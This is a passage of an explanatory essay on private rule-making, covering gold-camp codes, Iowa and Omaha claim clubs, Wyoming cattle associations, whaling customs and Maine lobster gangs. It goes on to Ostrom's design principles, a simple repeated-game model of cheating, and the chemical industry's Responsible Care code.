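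Chinese workers still made up a quarter of California's miners in the 1870 census, though HarpWeek's *Western Mining* notes that nobody knows how many of the region's Chinese miners owned a stake and how many worked for American companies or Chinese contractors. Where law or violence kept them from filing claims, they reworked ground that others had given up. Local miners at Mount Kare likewise tolerated highlanders from farther away in abandoned holes, as long as they drew no attention to themselves. So the use-it-or-lose-it rule left outsiders some ground, usually ground that nobody else wanted.

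### Claim clubs

Farmers in the Midwest had a different problem from the miners, because federal law already set out how they could get land. The government surveyed it, auctioned it at a minimum of $1.25 an acre, and then sold whatever was left to anyone at that price. Many settlers moved in before the auctions. *Squatter Constitutions* reports that more than 10,000 squatters were living in the Iowa country in 1836, two years before the first auctions there. A family that had cleared and fenced a farm could lose it at auction to a stranger with more money.

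Squatters formed claim clubs to prevent this. A club adopted a constitution, elected officers, registered its members' claims and settled disputes over them. At the auction, one man typically bid the minimum for each registered tract, and the crowd around him discouraged higher bids. The *History of Public Land Law Development* notes that in most accounts the clubs acted as a unit at the sale, although many squatters lacked the money even for their own claims. At the minimum price, 160 acres cost $200. If the scheme worked, it hurt rival bidders and the public treasury, which received only the minimum price.

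Historians long admired the clubs. *Squatter Constitutions* says the squatters were legally trespassers but in fact "just plain, honest farmers". Benjamin Shambaugh, a historian at the State University of Iowa, published some of the clubs' records around 1900, estimated that more than a hundred had operated in the territory, and made them a symbol of frontier democracy.

Allan Bogue, a later historian at the same university, tested this picture in 1958. He compared the three surviving club registers, from Fort Dodge, Johnson County and Poweshiek County, man by man with the county land records. Richards and Swierenga summarise his findings in *The Fort Dodge Claim Club, 1855-1856*. Members claimed more than the 160 acres that federal law allowed, traded claims freely, and seldom completed a purchase when the land office opened. Sometimes they gathered in large numbers to keep farmers off vacant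 land for the benefit of speculators in the club. Bogue concluded that claim speculators often used the clubs to extract payment from latecomers. He could confirm the existence of only 26 clubs in frontier Iowa.

Fort Dodge is the best-documented case. Between July 1854 and June 1856, its 255 members registered more than 83,000 acres, or about 320 acres each. A member had to make improvements worth $10 a month but did not have to live on the land, and local agents filed claims for people elsewhere. One agent, E. W. Hulbert, filed for six. Fifty-eight members sold all or part of their claims before the government sales began, and some claims changed hands as many as four times. Only 68 of the 255 bought any of their claimed land from the government. The members' early sales are better evidence of speculation than this last figure, because some of those who did not buy may have run out of money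 or moved on.

Charles Richards, a lawyer who moved to Fort Dodge in 1856, described how the club dealt with newcomers. Its members were mostly speculators, land agents and professional men. They marked each claim with a notice and a "foundation" of four logs, and warned immigrants that anyone who settled on it would be in danger. In the spring of 1856, Busey and Carr arrived with their families and livestock, found most of the land along the river empty, and built cabins on two of the claimed tracts. Under the preemption law, a settler who lived on public land could buy up to 160 acres at the minimum price before any auction. The club's attorney tried to stop the two men from filing under this law, but the land office ruled in their favor.

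Nearly the whole club then marched across the river to remove them. Carr and his wife stood in their doorway with guns, and he told the club's committee that he would shoot the first man inside his fence. They left him alone. At Busey's cabin they got him talking, came close enough to disarm him, and tarred, feathered and whipped him. The two outcomes fit Umbeck's argument that a miner's share depended on what he could hold by force. Some members left the club in disgust, and a grand jury indicted four of the men involved. A court convicted them, but the judge imposed only a nominal fine. The club broke up, and both settlers seem to have kept their land.

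Richards was Carr's lawyer and wrote from memory forty years later, so his account is not neutral, but it agrees with the land records. The editor who requested it in 1896 never printed it. Swierenga suspects this was because it contradicted the democratic picture of the clubs that historians then favoured.

Three registers are too few to represent every club, and the Fort Dodge club was a late one. In the 1830s, more squatters had farms to lose. But large claims also existed in the early years. In by-laws printed in 1837 and quoted by IAGenWeb, the settlers of Des Moines County allowed each person half a section, or 320 acres. In 1841, Congress set the limit at 160 acres.

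### The Omaha club in court

The club at Omaha, Nebraska, went further than the one at Fort Dodge. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Baker v. Morton* (1871), the court reporter described an organisation of 100 to 200 land speculators. They drove settlers from their claims, burned their cabins, and marched them under armed guard to the land office to withdraw their applications. If a man still refused, they tied a rope round his neck and threw him into the Missouri River repeatedly until he agreed.

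The county sheriff, the mayor, the secretary of the territory and the two chief officers of the land office all held high positions in the Omaha club. A settler who wanted protection from the club had to ask its own leaders. Richman proposed judging whether a rule is private by whose coercion stands behind it, and by that test the Omaha club was barely private.

Baker settled on a quarter section near Omaha in the spring of 1857, built a house, and bought the land under the preemption law on 10 August. A club member named Pierce claimed the same ground under the club's rules, which protected 320 acres for any claimant, resident or not. Pierce came to the house with other members and told Baker that they would hang or drown him unless he signed the land over. Baker signed on the same day he bought the land and received nothing in return. Pierce then borrowed $5,000 from Morton, a New York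 banker, and did not fully repay the loan. Morton won a court judgment for the debt and claimed that the judgment gave him a right to Baker's land.

Baker sued in 1860 and lost in the lower courts, but the U.S. Supreme Court found that the evidence clearly supported him. It held that a contract requires consent and that a man who signs in fear of his life has not consented, even if nobody has touched him. The banker had lent in good faith, but his judgment could attach only to land that Pierce really owned, and Pierce had never really owned Baker's land. Baker stayed on the land throughout, partly as Pierce's tenant, and took more than thirteen years to clear his title.

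The miners of 1849 had no mining law, and the first Iowa squatters had little legal protection. At Fort Dodge and Omaha, the law already protected actual settlers, and the clubs used threats to stop it from working.

### Cattle associations

The ranchers of the northern plains grazed their herds on public grass. Morriss explains that federal law gave farmers 160-acre homesteads but would not sell ranchers the huge tracts that cattle needed in dry country, so the ranchers divided the range among themselves through cattlemen's associations. Because herds from different ranches mixed on the open land, each rancher registered a brand, and at joint roundups the men marked every calf with the brand of the cow it followed.

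Ownership was hard to settle for a maverick, an unbranded calf with no mother in sight. By custom it belonged to whoever branded it first, and cowboys had started their own herds this way. In 1884 the legislature of Wyoming Territory passed a maverick law that banned this custom and put the Wyoming Stock Growers Association, the big ranchers' organisation, in charge of the roundups. The association auctioned the mavericks and used the money to pay its inspectors.

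The association also kept a blacklist. Its members refused to hire cowboys who owned cattle, and they barred suspected rustlers from the roundups. Without a roundup, a small rancher had trouble collecting his own animals from the open range. In Ogus's terms for modern licensing, a private body had gained statutory backing and was using it against competitors.

Small ranchers in Johnson County, Wyoming, planned a separate roundup for the spring of 1892. That April about fifty men, roughly half of them gunmen from Texas, rode into the county with a list of people to kill. They shot two, Nate Champion and Nick Ray, before about 200 residents surrounded the invaders at a ranch. The US cavalry ended the siege and took the invaders into custody, but no court convicted any of them.

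Morriss calls the raid "an attempt at mass murder", but he blames the land laws for the conflict behind it. Texas sold its public land to anyone who would buy it, and ranchers there fenced their property, improved their herds, and welcomed farmers as customers for land and supplies. The comparison is a good one because the same companies often ranched in both Texas and Wyoming. But Texans had a violent dispute of their own in 1883, when men who relied on open grass cut fences across much of the state. Morriss also acknowledges that Wyoming's cattlemen controlled the governorship, both US Senate seats and the legislature. Poor land law may explain why they felt insecure, but not why they could use a statute and hired gunmen against their neighbours.

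### Was the West "not so wild"?

The best-known favourable account of these groups is *An American Experiment in Anarcho-Capitalism* (1978), by the economists Terry Anderson and P. J. Hill. The paper uses land clubs, cattlemen's associations, mining camps and wagon trains to argue that people can protect property without a government, according to a summary titled *Market Protection of Property Rights*. People looked for less damaging ways than violence to settle disputes, such as arbitration and boycotts. Anderson and Hill do not count the groups as governments, because none had a legal monopoly on keeping order.

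Their argument holds up fairly well for relations among members. Miners with guns seldom shot each other over claims, and the clubs did settle disputes. The comparison with government also supports their argument, because California's officials taxed the Chinese unfairly, silenced them in court and paid militias to attack Indians. Critics of how the camps treated outsiders can't assume that the government of the day would have treated those outsiders better.

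These arrangements are harder to call voluntary. Busey never agreed to the Fort Dodge club's rules, and Baker agreed to Omaha's only because Pierce threatened to kill him. The mining codes also bound people who arrived after the vote. Bogue checked the registers of three clubs, including the Claim Association of Johnson County, Iowa, which Anderson and Hill use as an example of an effective club.

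Anderson and Hill concede that the disorders of the West generally show how much a society without government depends on agreement about who has which rights to begin with. Outsiders are the people least likely to agree. A Native Californian, a Chinese miner in Columbia and a homesteader at Fort Dodge all had reason to dispute the initial assignment of rights, and members met such disputes with force more readily than with arbitration.

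### Which exclusions did the codes need?

Any code that divides a scarce resource has to leave somebody out, because a crowd would use up the gain. A small group whose members know each other can also punish cheats more easily. So a group may have good reason to turn away people whom it can't watch or who won't do their share. A fair test is whether its rule excludes people for what they do, and whether a member who did the same thing would lose his place too. (The test applies equally to any rules that large AI companies write for smaller developers, or for those who release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.)

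The miners' duty to work a claim passes the test, because an American who left his ground idle could lose it like anyone else. In April 1856 the Fort Dodge club resolved to give absentee claimants until 15 June to appear in person or lose their claims. That rule also passes, because a man who lived in another town couldn't help his neighbours or show that he meant to farm.

Columbia's mining code did not need its ban on Asian miners to work. The camps' rules worked even though the camps were full of strangers who expected to move on, so the code did not depend on a small group whose members knew each other. A Chinese miner could understand as easily as one from Missouri that a pick left in a hole meant the claim was taken. Mexicans had more mining experience than most of the newcomers and already knew the work rule from Mexican law.

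The Fort Dodge club's attack on Busey and Carr was also unjustified. Busey and Carr had brought their families and built cabins, which is what the clubs' admirers said members wanted to do. The club attacked them for using land that its members were holding for resale.

The cattle associations are a harder case because some restriction was probably necessary. Too many animals would ruin the grass. A cowboy with his own brand could also put it on his employer's calves, and the old custom on mavericks made that theft hard to prove. But the association decided for itself who was a rustler, and it sold the disputed calves for its own benefit. It also let members put as many cattle on the public range as they could afford, while using the blacklist to keep cowboys from owning even a few.

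## When did private rules last, and why?

The gold camps kept their codes going for about two years before California began to back them, and the Fort Dodge claim club broke up soon after its attack on Busey. Private rules lasted much longer among whalers and lobstermen. American whalers kept most of their disputes out of court for more than a century, and Maine lobstermen still defend the kind of territories their predecessors set up in the nineteenth century. Members of both groups expected to need one another again and usually found out quickly when someone cheated, though they were no gentler than the miners.

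### Why captains kept the rules

Deal's *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish*, a history of British whaling law, draws on an 1820 account of the Greenland fishery by William Scoresby, a captain from Whitby in Yorkshire. Off Greenland, a whale belonged to a crew only while a line held it. When a boat harpooned a whale, the boat and its ship both hoisted flags to call friends to help and warn rivals off. Other captains presumed that a crew flying its flag still had hold of its whale, and anyone who disputed this needed convincing evidence.

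The rule could be harsh. If a ship was towing a dead whale through a storm and the line broke, the next ship could take the carcass. Scoresby defended this, arguing that any softer rule would start disputes about how closely the first crew had to follow a lost whale, and that other crews would leave loose whales alone for fear of a lawsuit. But he thought taking a whale with another ship's harpoon in it was robbery, unless the first crew had little or no chance of getting it back.

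He faced the problem himself in July 1812, when he was 22 and captain of the *Resolution*. He sent his boats to help the *John*, which had harpooned a whale. The *John*'s harpoon came out, and the *Resolution*'s men caught the whale and wanted to keep it. Scoresby agreed that the custom of the fishery was on their side, but he thought that "by the laws of honour" the whale belonged to the *John*. (The *John*'s captain was his father, which did not make the decision easier.)

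Whaling captains routinely helped each other with a catch. The helper got no share of the whale but could expect the same help later. A captain who took advantage of a rival's mistake in the ice might need that rival to rescue him a week later.

The whalers also met on land. Most British whaling ships came from a few ports in north-east England and Scotland, and New Bedford alone was home to half the American fleet in 1857. Captains also moved between the two fleets. Ellickson notes that 149 men from Nantucket had commanded British whaling ships by 1812. Crews stopped at sea to exchange letters and news, so they could hear gossip about a captain almost anywhere he sailed.

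### Did whalers really have rules?

Ellickson argued that whalers fitted their customs to the animals they hunted, with one rule for slow right whales and another for sperm whales. He found a third custom around the Galápagos Islands, where sperm whales swam in large schools. A ship that slowed a whale with a float on the end of a harpoon line shared the carcass equally with whoever killed it. The first ship to find a school could therefore attach floats to as many whales as possible and leave later arrivals to kill them.

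Much of the evidence for whalers' customs comes from court reports, and the best-known case shows why that is a problem. In 1867 a boat from the *Rainbow* harpooned a whale in the Sea of Okhotsk, but the whale escaped with the harpoon (the "iron") and line still in it. Boats from the *Hercules*, whose crews did not know that anyone was chasing the whale, found and killed it. The *Rainbow*'s master then came up, said they would find one of his harpoons in the whale, and took the whale when they did. It was worth about $3,000, and the owners of the *Hercules* sued. The common law favoured them, because a hunter had to take full possession of a wild animal to own it. But in *Swift et al. v. Gifford* (1872) the federal district court in Massachusetts upheld the custom that the iron holds the whale, provided the first crew is still in pursuit. Judge Lowell reasoned that the custom affected only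 one trade, that whalers had long accepted it, and that judges should uphold reasonable customs that prevent dangerous quarrels.

Neither side had disputed that the custom existed. Their lawyers agreed in writing what experienced witnesses would say about it, and the witnesses who appeared confirmed it. Deal (2011), in *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms*, examined the transcripts and depositions from this case and from *Heppingstone v. Mammen*, another Okhotsk dispute. He concluded that the judges had described a level of agreement among whalers "that never existed at sea". In *Heppingstone*, the *Richmond* had killed a whale that the *Oregon* had wounded and was about to lose. The *Richmond* gave up the carcass and asked for half, the *Oregon*'s captain refused, and a court in Hawaii split it equally. Deal found nothing resembling a norm in the crews' and experts' testimony. The *Hercules*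 had also asked for only half of its whale, which casts some doubt on whether everybody knew that the iron held it.

Deal (2010) argues in *Laws of Honour* that whalers had some general maxims that even experienced captains often understood poorly, and that they settled most disputes by compromise. They did so through peer pressure, physical intimidation, arbitration by captains who happened to be nearby, and a shared wish to bring home as much oil and bone as possible. Ellickson (2013) partly agreed in *The Entitlements of Unallied Hunters After a Sequential Capture*, accepting that hunters' customs were commonly opaque and that judges tried to turn them into definite rules. A laboratory experiment also counts against the simplest version of Ellickson's theory. *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property* (2012) reports that giving people two kinds of prey to hunt was not enough to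 produce two rules of capture.

Deal seems to have the stronger argument about how clear the whalers' rules were. But he agrees with Ellickson that the whalers were a close-knit community that settled disputes with little violence and few lawsuits, in ways that benefited its members as a group. If so, the whalers succeeded less because of how their rules were worded than because the men applying them knew each other.

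A Cape Cod whaler had to go to court to enforce the whalers' custom against someone outside the trade, who presumably had less to fear from their disapproval than another whaler would have had. Each crew on the Cape put its own mark on its explosive lances, which showed who had killed a whale when the carcass washed up. Whoever found the carcass customarily reported it for a reward. In April 1880 a man named Ellis found a finback on the beach at Brewster, 17 miles from where a Provincetown whaler had shot it three days before, and auctioned it instead of reporting it. In *Ghen v. Rich* (1881) the Massachusetts court made the buyer pay the whaler $71.05, because nobody would hunt finbacks if any chance finder could keep them. The court noted that nobody had disputed the whalers' right before.

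### When cheating does not pay

A simple model shows how much private rules depend on members dealing with each other again and noticing cheating. Suppose the members of a group deal with each other in rounds, such as whaling seasons. Each gets R per round while everyone keeps the rule. A member who cheats while the others comply gets T, which is more than R. Once the others notice, everyone stops cooperating and gets P, which is less than R, in every later round.

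Two more numbers matter. The first, d, is the weight a member puts on the next round compared with this one. If d = 0.9, a dollar next season counts as 90 cents now. The second, k, is the detection lag, the number of rounds in which the cheat collects T before the others notice.

Keeping the rule forever is worth R + Rd + Rd² and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Cheating is worth T for k rounds and P from then on:

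T(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) + P·d^k/(1 − d)

Compliance pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) leaves R ≥ T − d^k(T − P), and rearranging gives the condition:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 10, R = 6 and P = 2, the right-hand side is 4/8, or 0.5. The table gives the lowest d at which the rule enforces itself. The last column shows what happens if the prize for cheating rises from 10 to 30 and nothing else changes.

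| Rounds before others notice (k) | Lowest d when T = 10 | Lowest d when T = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A group that notices cheating at once can keep cooperating even if its members are rather impatient, but if cheating goes unnoticed for a dozen rounds, they need to care about the future almost as much as the present.

The value of d depends on both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A captain who values next season at 95 per cent of this one, and is sure to sail again, has a d of 0.95. If he thinks the chance of sailing again is only 60 per cent, his d drops to 0.57. That is still high enough for him to comply if others notice cheating within one round, but not if they take two. If everybody knows which season will be the last, nobody has a reason to comply in it. Nobody then has a reason to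 comply in the season before, because cooperation will end anyway, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season.

A contest that somebody can win outright has the same effect. The winner no longer needs the others' cooperation, and the losers have nothing left to protect by behaving well. Whalers competed hard, but no ship could take the whole fishery for good. If the players think there is a 40 per cent chance in each round that someone will win for good, d cannot be higher than 0.6, however patient they are. Cheating may also make a player more likely to win, which would raise T.

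Ellickson attributes the Okhotsk lawsuits to captains in a declining industry having fewer voyages ahead of them, which amounts to a fall in d. Deal's figures suggest that the stakes had changed as well. In 1858 the *Washington* came back from the Sea of Okhotsk with 600 barrels of oil, having lost one whale that yielded 175 barrels to another ship. In 1867 the average ship there took 665 barrels, but the *Hercules* took 290 and the *Rainbow* only 140, even with the disputed whale, so one more whale mattered a great deal to such ships. Deal warns against making too much of this, since the vast majority of bad seasons led to no lawsuit.

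When the inequality holds, a rule can enforce itself, but people won't necessarily keep it, because the same repeated game can also settle into a state where nobody cooperates. But people often cooperate more than the theory predicts. In single-round experiments where it predicts that strangers will contribute nothing to a common pot, they typically contribute 40 to 60 per cent of the amount that would be best for the group.

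In the model, members also threaten to end cooperation forever after a single breach. Groups need a milder response if they are to last, because members can mistake an accident for cheating. If the chance of that mistake were 5 per cent in each round, cooperation would last only twenty rounds on average, even if nobody ever cheated.

### Lobster gangs

Maine's lobster fishermen have their own rules about who may fish where. A person who wants to fish for lobsters there needs a state licence and, by custom, admission to the "harbor gang", the group that fishes from a particular harbour. Members may set traps only in their gang's territory. James Acheson, an anthropologist at the University of Maine, documented the system over fifteen years and made it a standard example of lasting private property rules. He told Soundings, in *Maine shooting has roots in a generations-old conflict*, that the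 informal rule on Matinicus is that anyone who wants to fish there has to live on the island. The state licence covers a much larger zone and has no such requirement.

The gangs can easily spot an intruder's traps, because they are tied to buoys that anyone in a passing boat can see. They warn him first. "You try not to go out and start a war," one captain told The Christian Science Monitor in *Backstory*. If he ignores the warning, they cut the lines to his traps, and he has little chance of recovering the traps from the seabed. The cutting is illegal, but the marine police rarely have enough evidence to act, because distance, fog or darkness hides whoever does it.

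Sometimes the lobstermen do fight. Brown Political Review describes a conflict among fifteen lobstermen that cost about $350,000 in lost and damaged equipment, or about $23,000 each. In 1993, trap-cutting, vandalism and death threats led to an emergency 90-day curfew in Portland Harbor. Any claim that the system is cheap because it uses no courts has to account for these conflicts.

Unlike whalers, lobstermen also cut a notch in the tail of a breeding female to mark her as such, and have adopted voluntary limits on traps. Petersen, in *The Lobster Gangs of Maine in a changing fishery*, thinks these habits probably explain why the fishery has remained viable while others have not. Landings had been rising since 1985 and passed 132 million pounds in 2016, which is consistent with good stewardship, although rising catches alone cannot show what caused them. *Capturing the Commons*, a paper on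 how the territories have changed, however, treats conservation as a secondary concern. It finds that boundary changes arose from conflicts over access to lobsters, in which the fishermen "artfully constructed" traditional lines that gave them more of the good lobster ground.

The two motives can work together. A gang that keeps others out may catch the offspring of the lobsters it spares, whereas a whaler who spared a young whale left it for the next ship. In 1984 the fishermen of Swans Island accepted much stricter conservation rules than the state's in the waters around their island, in return for state wardens enforcing those rules and keeping out boats from other harbours. Monhegan made a similar bargain in 1995.

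In that year Maine also passed a law that divided the coast into zones. A zone's licence holders can now set the number of traps, the fishing times and the number of traps per line by a two-thirds vote. The lobstermen's private rules had survived for generations without legal recognition, but by the 1990s the lobstermen wanted the state's help. Avi Perry, in a legal comment on Acheson's work, argues that under unusual financial stress even close-knit lobstermen may stop honouring the informal rules, and then the state has to step in. In the terms of the inequality, a lobsterman who may lose his boat this winter puts little weight on future seasons. Perry admits, though, that the record is too thin to prove a general breakdown.

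### Ostrom's eight principles

Lobster gangs and whalers are two cases, and scholars picked them partly because they make good stories. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked at many more. She studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, where many people draw on the same supply and what one takes is gone for the rest. In the 1980s she and her colleagues collected and coded a large number of cases, some in which the users' own institutions had lasted, occasionally for centuries, and some in which they had failed. She recalls the work in a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009). For weeks she looked for the specific rules that the successful groups shared, and found none. Then she tried a more general level and found eight features, which she published in 1990 as design principles. In plain words:

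1. Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is in proportion to the work, materials or money they put in.
3. Most of the people who have to live with the rules can help to change them.
4. Someone watches the resource and its users, and the watchers are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence.
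6. Members can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. The government does not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, small groups work inside larger ones. Farmers on one irrigation channel may have their own rules, for instance, while a wider body divides the water among the channels.

The fifth principle puzzled Ostrom. She had studied the police for fifteen years and knew the economists' argument that a penalty must outweigh the gain from the crime, even after allowing for the chance of not being caught. Yet the first penalty in many lasting systems was far too small to do that. She came to see the penalty mainly as a way to inform people. The offender learns that others have noticed and would probably notice again, and everyone else learns that the rule is still in force. Someone who broke the rule by mistake,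 or in a difficult week, can pay a small penalty and carry on.

In a village in the hills of Nepal, a farmer broke the irrigation rules after a verbal warning. Three adult members of the irrigation group took his cow from his fields, and it was kept in an enclosure in the middle of the village, where everyone knew whose it was. The village council distributed its milk until he paid a modest fee.

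Monitoring can take nearly as little effort. In one Peruvian irrigation system, farmers water one section of adjoining fields before moving on to the next. Each farmer waits beside his field while his neighbour finishes, so he sees any theft as it happens. In the notation above, k is about one, and nobody has to pay an inspector.

Ostrom drew the principles from the same cases she used to illustrate them, so later studies by others are a better test. Michael Cox, a graduate student who worked with her, coded 33 of these studies. Nine supported the principles strongly and 15 moderately, four were neutral, and five counted against them, one of them strongly. This is good support, but long-lived groups have also had more time to acquire good monitors and cheap tribunals, so these features may partly result from survival. One comparison from Nepal is suggestive because its two forests lay in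 the same ecological zone and served similar people. The forest whose users made their own rules grew back considerably. A government office ran the other forest, where users could not express a view on the rules, and conditions got worse.

Ostrom's principles describe existing systems rather than prescribe how to build new ones, and they do not explain why a group organises in the first place. She thought it unlikely that any such list could be both necessary and sufficient. Her seventh principle complicates the idea of order without the state. Groups without official recognition have survived for long periods, but they have had to rely almost entirely on unanimity to change their rules, because anyone who lost a vote could ask the authorities to intervene.

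### Good order among whalers, fewer whales

The fishery where the fast-fish, loose-fish rule worked best eventually lost nearly all its whales. Dutch, German and British ships hunted bowheads intensively between Greenland and Spitsbergen from 1611, and by 1911 no significant permanent population remained, according to *Bowhead Whales in the Eastern Arctic, 1611-1911* (Allen and Keay 2006). *Two Intense Decades of 19th Century Whaling Precipitated Rapid Decline* shows that substantial hunting of right whales around New Zealand lasted only two decades from the 1830s, because the hunters killed most of them so quickly. *An integrated approach to historical population assessment of the great whales* estimates that population at over 28,000 before whaling and at fewer than 40 mature females at its lowest point, early in the twentieth century.

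Sperm whales fared better. Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997), in *Natural Resources*, estimate that all the whaling fleets together killed 8 to 18 per cent of the original stock between 1805 and 1900. They doubt that even concentrated hunting greatly harmed the species' ability to reproduce, partly because whalers preferred large males. But Deal counts sperm whales among the stocks that whalers substantially reduced. On either view, the whalers' customs did not protect the animals. AZoLifeSciences' *Bowhead Whale Recovery Reflects Century-Old Whaling Patterns* (2026) describes a study of logbooks from more than 700 voyages, which found that bowheads are recovering only where large areas of dangerous sea ice had kept hunters out.

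Ellickson's hypothesis is consistent with the depletion of whales, since it concerns only group members' own gains and losses. The whalers' norms may even have made the depletion worse. A captain who knew that a whale belonged to someone else went to find another, so the fleet killed more whales overall.

Deal gives a more innocent explanation for the missing quotas, arguing that until about 1850 most whalers believed whales could not run out. Charles Morgan, a whaling agent in New Bedford, told an audience in 1830 that voyages were getting longer only because the whales had moved to safer waters. He worried instead that competing American ports might flood the market with oil. By the time whalers recognised the damage, in the 1850s and 1860s, coal oil and petroleum were replacing whale oil, and they had little reason to save the whales. Deal is probably right about what most whalers believed,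 but people had been warning about overhunting since the middle of the eighteenth century, and Morgan himself admitted in 1837 that ships no longer usually came home full. Whalers had less reason to investigate these signs of decline than to investigate a stolen whale.

### Conditions for a lasting private code

The following conditions fit the long-lived cases. A group can manage for a while without some of them. The gold miners, for example, were mostly strangers, but they could see at a glance whether a man was working his claim.

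- The members are few and know who the other members are. A harbour gang can recognise a stranger's traps.
- They expect to deal with each other again and cannot see the last round coming.
- Others notice a breach quickly, preferably in the course of their ordinary work, like the Peruvian farmers waiting for water.
- Penalties start small and grow, so that a mistake does not destroy cooperation and a repeated offence costs more than it earns.
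- The stakes stay fairly stable. A sudden fortune or the threat of ruin can make a single breach worth more than years of good relations.
- The harm from a breach falls on members, who then have a reason to complain. Whalers had no rule against killing too many whales, and the other five conditions did nothing to supply one.

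## What happened when modern industries wrote their own safety codes?

Much of the harm from a chemical leak or a reactor accident falls on outsiders, so safety codes lack one of the conditions that helped private rules last. Between 1974 and 1989, geneticists, nuclear utilities and chemical companies wrote conduct rules for dangerous work anyway, and the results differed a good deal.

The members of an industry share a reputation. Barnett and King (2008) treat it as a commons in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, like a pasture that any one user can spoil for the rest. They cite Jarrell and Peltzman's finding that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

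So each firm wants the others to behave, but also has a reason to free ride, or benefit from a shared effort without contributing to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $10 million filter would improve the industry's reputation, and that the improvement is worth $50 million, spread evenly over 160 firms. The firm that buys the filter gets back about $300,000. If one giant firm instead collects a quarter of the benefit, it gets $12.5 million, so it buys the filter whatever the others do.

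### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American chemical industry was already unpopular, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant could tell chemical companies apart. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, responded with a voluntary code called Responsible Care. Its roughly 180 member firms had to adopt the code or leave the association.

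According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the firms took on ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in total. These covered the procedures and staff a firm should have, but set no limit on its pollution. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a firm could have met it by using less paper in its offices.

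Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. No one outside the firm had to verify the assessment. The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, since it often restricts competitors from agreeing to punish another competitor.

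There were plausible reasons to expect the code to work anyway. Executives met often, and those whose firms lagged might feel ashamed in front of the others. Engineers who discussed the people living near their plants and a product's whole life cycle might come to care about both. Some pollution is wasted material, so a firm that learned how a rival had cut it could save money by doing the same. If these effects mattered, members should have reduced their pollution faster than other chemical firms.

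### How King and Lenox tested it

Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used the 1987 to 1996 reports from 3,606 chemical plants, which belonged to about 1,500 firms. Responsible Care had 130 of these firms as members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The members were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

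Adding up pounds of chemicals would have been misleading, because the list ran from phosgene, a war gas, to food colouring. King and Lenox therefore weighted each of 246 chemicals by how small a spill triggers an emergency report under federal law. For arsenic the threshold is one pound, and for isopropyl alcohol it is 5,000. The weight is one divided by the threshold, so a plant that releases 10 pounds of arsenic scores 10, while a plant that releases 10,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol scores 2. In symbols, a plant's total is

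E = Σ (w × e)

where e is the pounds released of each chemical and w is its weight.

Big plants release more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For every narrow sector in every year, King and Lenox estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit:

E* = a + b·s + c·s²

Here s is the plant's size, which they measured by number of employees, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to that sector and year. The gap between E and E*, put on a standard scale, shows whether a plant is dirtier or cleaner than its peers. They averaged the gaps over each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and tracked that average from year to year.

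King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care had sped up its members' improvement. When they compared members with other firms, allowing for size, sector, visibility and past pollution, members improved more slowly relative to their sectors. When they instead compared each firm with itself over time, to control for lasting differences between firms, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This second method relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme did no good than that it did harm.

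The industry as a whole did much better than this suggests. Its toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. They fell faster after 1990, but the acceleration came from firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that activists and others may have turned their attention to the non-members.

Some of the result might come from members reporting their emissions more carefully than nonmembers, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The statistical models also explain very little of the year-to-year change, because a plant's pollution tends to stay flat until the plant installs new equipment and then drop all at once. And the codes covered more than toxic releases.

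### Why poor performers joined

Economists call it adverse selection when a group can't tell good applicants from bad ones and the bad ones have more to gain by joining. If the public can't see how members of an industry code behave, membership is most useful to a firm with bad practices to hide. After an accident, that firm can say it followed the industry's accepted practice. A careful firm gains less from membership and may eventually leave to avoid being associated with careless ones.

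King and Lenox found that firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they polluted more than their peers or operated in dirtier sectors. They did not find that dirty firms were rushing to join after 1990 or that clean firms were leaving.

Larger firms, firms that made mostly chemicals, and firms with familiar names also joined more often. King and Lenox measured familiarity by asking business students which companies they recognised. Like the giant in the filter example, such firms have the most to lose from the industry's bad name, so covering for a poor record was not the only motive for joining. Even the dirty firms might have joined for an innocent reason, since they had the most to learn.

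Once a firm has joined an industry code, it has an incentive to free ride. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the harm from failing to self-regulate often falls on the industry collectively rather than on the firm responsible. A member that does nothing about its pollution keeps all the money it saves but bears only a fraction of the damage to the industry's reputation.

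A trade association can also protect its industry's reputation without protecting anything else. Pollution hurts a chemical industry only if people object to it, whereas a fishing village that overfishes goes hungry regardless of public opinion. Barnett and King found that one firm's accident did more harm to other chemical firms after a major crisis, and less after the industry set up Responsible Care. Their evidence suggests that members shielded the wider industry too. The programme therefore seems to have helped chemical companies in years when King and Lenox found no benefit to people living near the plants.

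### More pollution, fewer accidents

King and Lenox could not fully answer the objection that members might have made slow progress because firms that found pollution hard to cut were the ones that joined, rather than because of the code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) addressed this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001.

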